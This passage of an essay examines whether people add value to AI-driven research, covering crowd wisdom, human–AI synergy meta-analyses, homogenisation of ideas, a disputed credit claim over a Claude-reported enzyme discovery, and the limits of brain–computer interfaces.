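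Students who saw other people's guesses moved towards them. The guesses became less varied, but their average became no more accurate, and the students became more confident. An identity explains how this can happen:

(crowd's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 120 and 130. In each later round, everyone moves halfway towards the group's average.

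| Round | Guesses | Crowd's average | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80, 90, 120, 130 | 105 | 450 |
| Second | 92.5, 97.5, 112.5, 117.5 | 105 | 131 |
| Fourth | 101.9, 103.1, 106.9, 108.1 | 105 | 32 |

The individual guesses are now more accurate on average, but the crowd's combined guess is exactly as wrong as before. By the fourth round, all four guesses are too high, so an outsider who consulted the group would see close agreement on a wrong answer.

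Sharing guesses doesn't always have this effect. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that crowds became more accurate when everybody had equal influence, because people with worse guesses tended to revise them more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the crowd drifted towards that person's guess, whether it was right or wrong. An AI system that advises everyone is in a similar position, so its mistakes could spread unusually far.

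#### The collective intelligence factor

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally cleverer than others. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40 per cent of the variation in scores. The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members and with that of its cleverest member. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns more equally in conversation.

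Other psychologists disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that, in their experiments, individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. That year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how group members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

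The larger dataset makes the factor more plausible, though outside teams have had less success finding it. Either way, the factor only measures how a group performs relative to other groups, so a group can be better than most at brainstorming and still produce fewer ideas than its members would have produced working alone.

### People working with AI

Joseph Licklider, a pioneer of interactive computing, imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) traces the hope for human–AI synergy to this idea, but says that studies demonstrating synergy are still rare. Synergy means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, which is a much stricter test than whether AI helps the person.

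*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results include the AI working alone. Both reviews measure differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

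| The combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of g = −0.35 means that the average combination scored at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results. AI clearly helped people, but on average the better partner working alone did better than the combination.

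In the 2024 review, the average effect of combining people and AI differed widely between tasks. It was −0.27 when they had to choose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they had to create something, such as text or images. The gain on creation tasks is the most encouraging evidence for pooled creativity, but it is based on only 34 results, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero.

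Which partner was stronger mattered more. Combinations beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one study that show this pattern. The last column below is a calculation that assumes the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | If someone always picked the right answer of the two |
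|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, the person knew things that the AI did not, so synergy was possible. The pairs judging hotel reviews chose poorly between the person's judgment and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI.

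In a more serious example from medicine, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, only slightly higher than the 74 per cent scored by those with only their usual resources, even though GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

#### Stronger models and better teamwork

If the pattern holds as AI improves, people will go from helping to getting in the way on more tasks. The 2026 review is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly, because it covers different tasks from the earlier review. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind the best available in October 2026. AI agents also did most of the reviewing. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company matched 83 per cent of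 the decisions about which papers to include.

People may also be working badly with AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that results were better when people and AI did different parts of the job, though other features of those experiments could explain this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the earlier experiments and found more promising results when people were told whether their answers were right and saw explanations from the AI. With practice, some of the people judging hotel reviews might have learned when to accept the AI's answer over their own.

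In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 Procter & Gamble employees to develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with the ideas of individuals without AI, judges rated those from pairs without AI about 0.24 standard deviations higher, those from individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and those from pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding a human colleague therefore barely raised the average for someone who already had AI. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an idea in the top tenth, which matters more than the average if the company needs only one good product. No AI worked alone in the experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the people added anything to the AI.

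#### What happened in chess

Chess players have tried working with machines for much longer. In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat him, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. This match ended 3–3, probably because the computers removed the tactical mistakes that had separated the players.

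In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to people, computers and any combination of the two, which players called centaurs when they teamed up. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. They were far weaker at chess than their programs, but they were very good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to believe.

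This advantage didn't last. Centaurs still beat programs playing alone by 53 wins to 42 in a 2014 freestyle contest, according to press reports. But programs then improved greatly, especially after developers began adopting neural networks in 2017. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think for days, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. The human contribution to winning therefore probably became negligible between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s.

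A skilled human partner can become a burden to a strong program. Suppose a program finds the best move 95 times in 100, and its partner overrules it ten times. The partner corrects four of the program's five mistakes but also spoils six good moves, so the team finds the best move only 93 times. If the program improves to 99, the partner can correct at most one mistake but can still spoil good moves.

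Centaurs, teams of a human and a chess program, kept an advantage over programs playing alone for well over a decade after Deep Blue's victory, so a machine that beats the best human can still benefit from human help. People may stay useful in research for longer than they did in chess, because researchers have to choose which problems to work on and chess players don't. But the chess example doesn't support the idea that human and machine abilities are complementary by nature, since they were complementary only while the programs had particular weaknesses that people could see.

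### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can also make people's work more similar, which researchers call homogenisation, even as it improves each person's work. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser demonstrated both effects in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote without help, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five.

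Readers who didn't know how the stories were written rated those from writers with access to five AI ideas about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful than the unaided ones. Usefulness included things such as whether a publisher could develop the story into a book. Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. But the stories written with AI ideas were about 10 per cent more similar to one another.

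Each writer had a good reason to use the AI, but its use made the collection less varied. Across studies, Holzner and colleagues also found that people with AI produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but that their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). The diversity figure comes from only six comparisons, mostly with models from 2022 to 2024, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

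#### Why variety matters more when only the best idea counts

Losing variety does little harm if every idea gets used. Most readers of a company newsletter, for example, would be happy with articles that were slightly better and slightly more alike. But in research, a single excellent idea can be worth more than a thousand decent ones, so the value of a pool of ideas depends on the best one.

The table shows how this changes the effect of AI help. Quality is given in standard deviations above the average unaided idea and is assumed to follow a bell curve. AI help raises the average by 0.27, as in the studies Holzner and colleagues reviewed. It also narrows the spread of quality by a fifth, a figure invented for this example.

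| Number of ideas | Expected best without AI | Expected best with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.86 |

Machine help is clearly worth having when producing a single idea. It makes almost no difference to the best of ten ideas, and the best of a thousand is better without it. The advantage of a large unaided pool disappears if nobody can tell which idea is best, so it is worth most in fields with reliable tests, such as mathematics.

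#### Later studies of homogenisation

Several later studies support Doshi and Hauser's findings. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-examined an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas developed with ChatGPT, 94 per cent overlapped with somebody else's, while every idea developed without it was unique. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

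But homogenisation depends on how people use the AI. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people earlier answers to a creativity task, with different amounts of AI material mixed in. Seeing many AI ideas didn't make individuals' ideas more creative, but it made the group's ideas more diverse as a whole. In a modified version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman drew the opening ideas from ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds and tastes. The stories were as varied as those written without AI. So the loss of variety in the original experiment may have come largely from giving everyone suggestions in the same style, which better software could avoid.

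### Similar answers from different models

A network could also get variety by using models from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that this helps less than one might expect, because each model repeats itself and different models give similar answers. In one example, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

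Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and got a different result. About 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and some answers offered several metaphors. In a set of answers supplied by the original researchers, the river appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in 3 per cent.

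The two-cluster description therefore seems wrong, but the newer models still hardly look original, since they produced one very common answer and some rare ones. Responses about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example exaggerates the problem.

Their objection to the original measurements is more important. Software can turn each answer into a list of numbers and score how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. The original researchers treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared them with scores for answers to unrelated questions, which are close to zero. But two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs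 of answers to the same question scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real.

*Artificial Hivemind* also didn't compare the models with people, who might also often choose rivers. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett made that comparison in 2025 using standard creativity tests, and found that different models' answers were more alike than different people's, even after allowing for differences in format. This is better evidence that people add variety, although short tests with household objects are very different from scientific research.

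More attempts don't necessarily produce more distinct ideas either. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the prompt alone reliably increased the variety of models' answers. The models could already produce the rarer metaphors, and a different prompt was enough to get more of them.

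### Independent people and the case against merging them

People can add variety because they don't share the models' blind spots, but only if they think independently of the machines and of one another. A researcher who starts every project by asking the same chatbot as everyone else adds much less variety.

So the best argument from creativity for including people is also a reason not to merge them into a single network. Constant sharing would spread good ideas quickly, but it would also pull everyone towards the same early ideas, as it did in the Zurich experiment.

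In 2018, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested a compromise between working alone and constantly sharing ideas. They gave groups of three a puzzle in which players look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some players never saw the others' routes, some always did, and some saw them only from time to time.

| Contact between players | Average route | Best route |
|---|---|---|
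| None | Worst | Very good |
| Constant | Good | Worse than with no contact |
| Occasional | Good | Very good |

Players with occasional contact could learn from a better route and then had time to explore on their own. The puzzle has a single measurable goal, so better routes were easy to recognise, and the experiment didn't test the hard part of selection, which is judging which ideas are better. Still, it suggests that a creative network should connect people and then leave them alone for a while, which a permanent merger would prevent.

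Developers could also get independent ideas from machines by training models on different material, giving them different goals, or preventing them from seeing one another's work. Human variety is valuable now because it already exists and nobody has to design it. To show that an intelligence explosion needs human variety, someone would have to find important ideas that people keep producing and that deliberately varied machines keep missing. The experiments so far haven't tested this, because they compare people with standard models under standard instructions.

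### Whose ideas they are

Even if pooling works, it can be hard to tell how much the machines contributed. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued for two decades that talk of creative networks hides the people who do the creative work. In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) called the hive mind "for the most part stupid and boring" and objected to the importance people had given to Wikipedia.

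His 2009 essay *Confusions of the Hive Mind*, in Communications of the ACM, discusses the idea that intelligence or creativity might emerge from the internet's "computing clouds". Millions of people upload their thoughts, pictures and links, often anonymously and without payment. He wrote that believers in an emerging global intelligence then pretend this material came from a supernatural source. If people credit the cloud instead of its contributors, the owners of the computers can grow rich while musicians and journalists lose their livelihoods. He preferred Ted Nelson's 1960s proposal that people make tiny payments to one another for access to files.

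Lanier also doubted that anyone could measure machine intelligence fairly, because people lower their own standards to make software look clever. This warning is useful and fits experiments in which people trust an AI too much, but it doesn't apply to tests whose results don't depend on an observer's impression, such as a computer-checked proof of an unsolved conjecture.

Lanier later applied the argument to machine translation in *The Myth of AI*. Translation programs learned from the work of human translators and needed fresh examples because language keeps changing. The public saw the programs as intelligent machines, while the translators' income shrank. If the programs continue to need fresh examples, people are still part of the system whether or not anyone pays them. But this argument is as much about fairness as necessity, since people could deserve payment even for ideas that a machine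 needed only once.

#### The disputed enzyme discovery

A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to assign credit. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude had found repeating stretches of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

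According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of these enzymes. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report for people to review, and the scientists then tested the finding in their laboratory. By Anthropic's account, the machines generated most of the ideas and did much of the selecting.

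Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said this was essentially his own unpublished finding. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". He had used Claude extensively and said it had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. The Irish Times carried a New York Times report on his claim, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Scripps News reported that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

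There are at least three explanations:

- Material from the Copenhagen team reached the model during training. Mestre considers this possible but says he has no proof.
- Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and guided the search more closely, than the announcement suggests. Mestre thinks this is more likely.
- The agents found the same thing independently. Research groups often do, and both searches examined DNA that exists whether or not anyone has described it.

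The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders can't tell whether the machines made the discovery themselves or got it from people. Anthropic could help by publishing its instructions to the agents and records of their search, and by letting an outside auditor check whether the training data included any of the Copenhagen material.

Outside scientists also disagreed about how much had been discovered. The team had not worked out what the sequences do, and Mestre says they are nothing like CRISPR. Scripps News quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who thinks AI is good at finding rare things in large amounts of data but less good at imaginative breakthroughs. He pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change in the agents using their own judgement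 about what was interesting, but said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

The dispute may affect what people are willing to share. Mestre says he is moving his work from Claude to open-source models and has urged other scientists to consider doing the same. Finkelstein expects many to hesitate before giving unpublished results to such tools. If they withhold their results, AI systems can still learn from the papers once they are published, but will lose early access to the ideas least likely to be in anyone else's data.

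## Connecting brains directly to machines

People mostly pass ideas to machines by typing or speaking, and they choose what to send. A neural link would connect the brain itself, which is the closest way to absorb a person into the machine network. If an intelligence explosion depended on such links, it couldn't happen until they worked much better than they do now.

### Why some people want to merge with AI

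Ray Kurzweil has the best-known timetable for connecting brains to machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeats his 2005 predictions that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that people will merge with machines by 2045. He expects tiny devices in the brain to connect the neocortex, the outer layer involved in most complex thinking, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The extra computing power would work as part of the user's own mind.

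In Kurzweil's account, the merger of people and machines is mainly a result of progress in AI, though the merged minds would then add to that progress. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described machines that improve their own designs in an ever faster cycle, which people without enhancements could not follow. He also expects AI to catch up with people 16 years before the merger. He does count the merger as part of what he means by the Singularity, but that definition doesn't show that machines would stop improving without it. Press accounts sometimes treat the merger as the cause of the explosion. In Mehr News Agency's *اسپری استنشاقی مغز و رایانه را بهم متصل می کند*, which relays a report from the Independent, people and machines merge in 2045 and an uncontrollable intelligence explosion follows.

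Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, wants people to keep up with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes 2018 remarks in which he said the company's long-term purpose was a connection to the brain fast enough to make people "symbiotic with AI". He thought fingers were too slow for this. Axios' *How Elon Musk's Neuralink brain chip got approval for a human trial* (2024) notes that the company markets its device as a medical treatment, while Musk has also talked about merging people with AI.

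Sam Altman gave a similar reason in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He expected conflict if people and AI were separate species that both wanted to be dominant, so he thought a merger was probably the best outcome for people. Without one, they might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman's merger could be much looser than Musk's. He thought it might involve electrodes or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun with phones and social media.

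Both men want a merger because they fear that AI will leave people behind. But AI can only do that if it can advance without people, so their fear is a poor starting point for arguing that AI needs people to advance.

### How a brain–computer interface works

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Neuralink's current implant reads signals. Vance's magazine article *The Merge*, which has the same title as Altman's post, describes how Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive the implant, on 28 January 2024. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

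Moving a cursor with such an implant takes four steps:

1. Neurons near an electrode fire brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and the electrode detects them.
2. During setup, the person tries to move a hand in known directions, and software learns which patterns of spikes go with which direction.
3. In normal use, the software compares new spikes with those patterns and estimates the movement the person intends.
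4. The cursor moves, and the person sees the result and corrects it.

Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when somebody tries to move right and 10 times when they try to move left. A reading of 35 suggests they are trying to move right. One neuron is unreliable, so the software combines the signals from many electrodes. The user also learns. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's published figures, participants start by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

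Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but get a poorer signal. In electroencephalography (EEG), each electrode on the scalp picks up the activity of a huge number of neurons blurred together.

Writing to the brain means making neurons fire, usually with an electric current or a magnetic pulse. This is less advanced than reading, partly because it is harder to learn by trial and error. If a decoder moves a cursor left when the user meant right, everyone can see the mistake and the software can adjust. But nobody knows which neurons would have to fire to give a person the thought that the third step of a proof is wrong, and the pattern probably differs from person to person. Electrodes are also imprecise, because their current spreads to neurons that nobody meant to activate.

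Writing information into the nervous system works best where scientists know how the nerves are arranged. Cochlear implants succeed partly because different places along the inner ear respond to different pitches. Vision has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister reported that after decades of work on retinal implants, every recipient was still legally blind. A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, did better in a trial published in 2025, in which most participants regained some ability to read letters. Sending ideas to the neocortex would be much harder than sending letters to the eye.

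Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives a reason to doubt that an implant could install a physical skill the way a computer installs a program. If engineers copied a concert pianist's brain activity into a beginner, that activity would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting errors. Stimulation might speed up practice, but the beginner would still need practice to fit the skill to their body. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to write into the brain.

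### What interfaces can do in late 2026

Neuralink reported 21 participants in January 2026, though some news reports in September gave an outdated figure of roughly a dozen. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that on 25 November the company put the total so far at "30+" and announced that US regulators had approved its first "pivotal" trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

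Researchers often compare the speed of interfaces in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* describes a drawing system in which the user picks one of ten targets every four seconds. Each pick carries at most about 3.3 bits, so the system can carry at most 0.83 bits a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, and the table uses this figure to convert typing and speech speeds to bits per second.

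| Interface | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers, a headband for moving a cursor | | 0.3–0.5 |
| Drawing system | One of ten targets every 4 seconds | At most 0.83 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Neuralink, typing | Up to 40 words a minute | About 3 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | About 5 |
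| Neuralink, moving a cursor | | Over 10 for one participant |

Another team, at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute in 2023 with electrodes on the surface of the brain, but about a quarter of the words were wrong.

The Neuralink figures come from the company, and cursor tests count bits differently from text. Cursor tests also differ from one another. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only about 5 to 6. Comparing each interface with a mouse in the same kind of test is therefore safer. In those comparisons, the headband was less than a tenth as fast as a mouse, and Neuralink's fastest participant was slightly faster than an average mouse user. That is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move their hands,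 but it gives an able-bodied researcher little reason to have brain surgery.

#### Plans without results

Much of the news about brain interfaces is about what companies hope to do. On the last day of 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and almost entirely automate its surgery (*Elon Musk*, Becker's Hospital Review). The company may have increased production, but its published counts rose only from 21 to "30+" in ten months.

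In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent on a different approach, described in Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Doctors would take neurons grown outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record their activity, and light would stimulate them. This could reduce the damage that threads do to brain tissue, but the patent doesn't show that the approach works.

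Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. The company hopes to reach far more neurons with less surgery by using ultrasound, and molecules instead of electrodes. The funding suggests that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence of how well the technology will work.

Kurzweil became an adviser to another company, Subsense, in September 2026. Subsense wants people to inhale electrically charged nanoparticles that would travel from the nose to the brain. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," Kurzweil said at an event at the company's headquarters, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. The cap on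 display there was a non-working mock-up. Inc. Russia, citing Fortune, reports that Subsense has raised $27 million, is still experimenting on mice, and may never get its technology out of the laboratory.

None of this comes close to linking a neocortex to the cloud. Kurzweil expects that link in the 2030s, so he could still be right, but the systems that have worked in people so far mostly move cursors, produce text or restore a sense.

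### Joining brains to one another

A network of human minds would also have to carry information between brains. In *BrainNet* (2018), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues tested a small network of this kind at the University of Washington. They divided 15 people into groups of three and put the members of each group in separate rooms. Each group played a simplified Tetris in which the only decision was whether to turn a falling block upside down to fill a gap.

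Two "senders" could see the gap, but the "receiver", who controlled the block, could not. To send "yes" or "no", a sender stared at one of two lights flashing at different speeds, and EEG electrodes detected which speed appeared in the sender's brain activity. A magnetic coil then sent a pulse to the back of the receiver's head. A strong pulse made the receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate", and a weak one did not. The receiver also chose by staring at a flashing light. The senders then saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

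The groups made the right final choice 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each group, the researchers also reversed one sender's answer in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers learned over the session to rely more on the other sender. People can therefore learn whom to trust from flashes of light alone, which is useful for any group that pools judgements.

Very little information passed between the brains. Each sender could transmit one bit per round, and safety rules required eight seconds between the two pulses, so the receiver got less than a quarter of a bit per second. The game would have been much easier if a sender could have said "turn it" aloud. On a measure of the information shared between a sender's answer and a receiver's choice, where 1 is a perfect connection, the reliable senders averaged 0.34 and the sabotaged ones 0.05.

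In 2015 Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues linked rats' brains with implanted electrodes and used the linked brains to solve simple computing problems, including forecasting the weather from local airport data. The rats didn't know they were forecasting anything. The network used their brain tissue but not their understanding, so linking brains doesn't necessarily pool their knowledge.

Human brain-to-brain links do not seem to have advanced much since BrainNet. A May 2026 survey, *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces*, still uses BrainNet as its example and describes an "Internet of Brains" as a concept that faster mobile networks might help bring about. BrainNet's slow parts were reading the senders' brains and writing to the receiver's, so faster networks would not have helped it.

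### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, dispute Musk's assumption that people think much faster than they can type. They estimate that human behaviour of almost any kind carries only about 10 bits of information a second.

They work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. In typing, for example, hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text comes out the same. A very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 strings.

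To check whether the typist's fingers limit the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory, so the two stages can be timed separately. In a record attempt, the studying took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning which one it was meant taking in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The solver's hands were hardly a limit at that stage, yet the rate was about the same as for typing.

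The rate differs for other activities. People memorise strings of ones and zeros at about 5 bits a second, read at 28 to 45, and recognise objects at 30 to 50. Estimates for speech are 13 or 39, depending on the study and how fully it accounts for the predictability of language. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore rough, but all these rates are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits that the senses take in every second.

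If Zheng and Meister are right, Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may be unable to get around.

#### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Someone crossing a rocky beach constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about them.

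Zheng and Meister had considered one kind of unconscious processing, the way vision adapts to its surroundings. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop brains tuned to near-vertical lines. But narrowing the range of likely angles from 180 degrees to 40 requires only about two bits of information, even if the kitten needs weeks to absorb it. This is a good reply for that sort of learning, but it doesn't cover how the brain controls someone's muscles as they walk on rocks.

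In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimates speech at about 40 bits a second and body posture at about 465. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to want higher figures, but he doubts stories in which implants let people transcend their limits.

Boxuan Jiang raises the more basic difficulty that every measurement so far comes from people using their natural bodies, so thought might run faster than any experiment has yet detected. The blindfolded cube solvers make this less likely but don't rule it out. Better implants could test it directly. If users reached 100 bits a second in a task where mouse users manage 10, Zheng and Meister's prediction would be wrong. Neuralink's best published cursor speed is far below that.

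### What eight billion connected brains would add

If everyone on Earth had a perfect implant and used it without sleeping, eight billion people at 10 bits a second would produce 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes, every second. Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centres, can exchange about 8 terabytes a second with its memory, which is 800 times as much. Using Angle's figure for posture, humanity would produce 465 gigabytes a second, about a seventeenth of the chip's memory transfer rate.

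A bit of human judgement can be worth far more than a bit of raw data, even if people look negligible as a source of data. Choosing one experiment out of 1,024 takes ten bits. If the choice saves a laboratory from spending a year on the wrong experiment, those ten bits matter more than most of the numbers that pass through the chip that day. Jiang makes the related point that a short sentence can convey a lot because the listener already knows so much and only needs to learn what has changed.

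However, this defence of human judgement weakens the case for a neural link. If a few bits are enough, people can send them with a keyboard. Suppose a scientist thinks about a machine's proposal for an hour, then types a 200-word answer at 40 words a minute. An implant that transmitted the answer instantly would save five of the 65 minutes. When people slow research down, most of the delay comes from reading and thinking, which faster output would not shorten.

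A brain-machine link would have to speed up a scientist's thinking to make a large difference. Chips connected to her brain might do part of the work, for example by checking her reasoning as she went along, but an AI system on her desk could also do that without access to her neurons.

### Bostrom's doubts and the help AI might give

Nick Bostrom used a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to explain why he didn't expect brain implants to be the main route to superhuman intelligence. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept those risks, but a healthy person could get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body.

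He also thought that the main difficulty was interpreting data, not getting it into the brain. The eyes already deliver information quickly, but making sense of it takes time, even though the brain has a great deal of specialised tissue for the task. Extra input would therefore do little good unless engineers also improved the parts of the brain that interpret it.

Bostrom's other objection is that brains can't exchange thoughts the way computers exchange files, because they have no common format. Each person's concepts develop from their own experience. A device that translated one person's thoughts into another's would have to interpret both, and building it might require solving much of the problem of AI first. Bostrom considered whether a brain might gradually learn to use a permanent implant, as Neuralink's participants learn to move a cursor, but he doubted that this would give people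 much that they couldn't get through their eyes and ears.

The evidence since 2014 supports most of this. Implants have become faster, but their users are patients. The best cursor control roughly matches a mouse, while the speech implants of 2023 produced words at most about half as fast as ordinary speech. Nobody has shown that an implant makes anyone better at designing AI.

The best reply is that AI might speed up the research. Decoding brain activity already relies on machine learning, and better AI could find patterns that people have missed, design safer materials, or work out how individual brains represent ideas. A superintelligent system might take a year to solve problems that would take neuroscientists a century. Kurzweil's expectation of a merger by 2045 is much easier to believe if human-level AI arrives first and does a lot of the research.

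That reply makes a merger more likely but not more necessary. If people need very advanced AI to build the links, they cannot have needed the links to produce that AI. The links could still be needed later, but only if the AI got stuck on something that connected brains could do. Chalmers expected the opposite, that biological tissue would eventually hold an enhanced mind back.

### Whether the enhanced person would still be you

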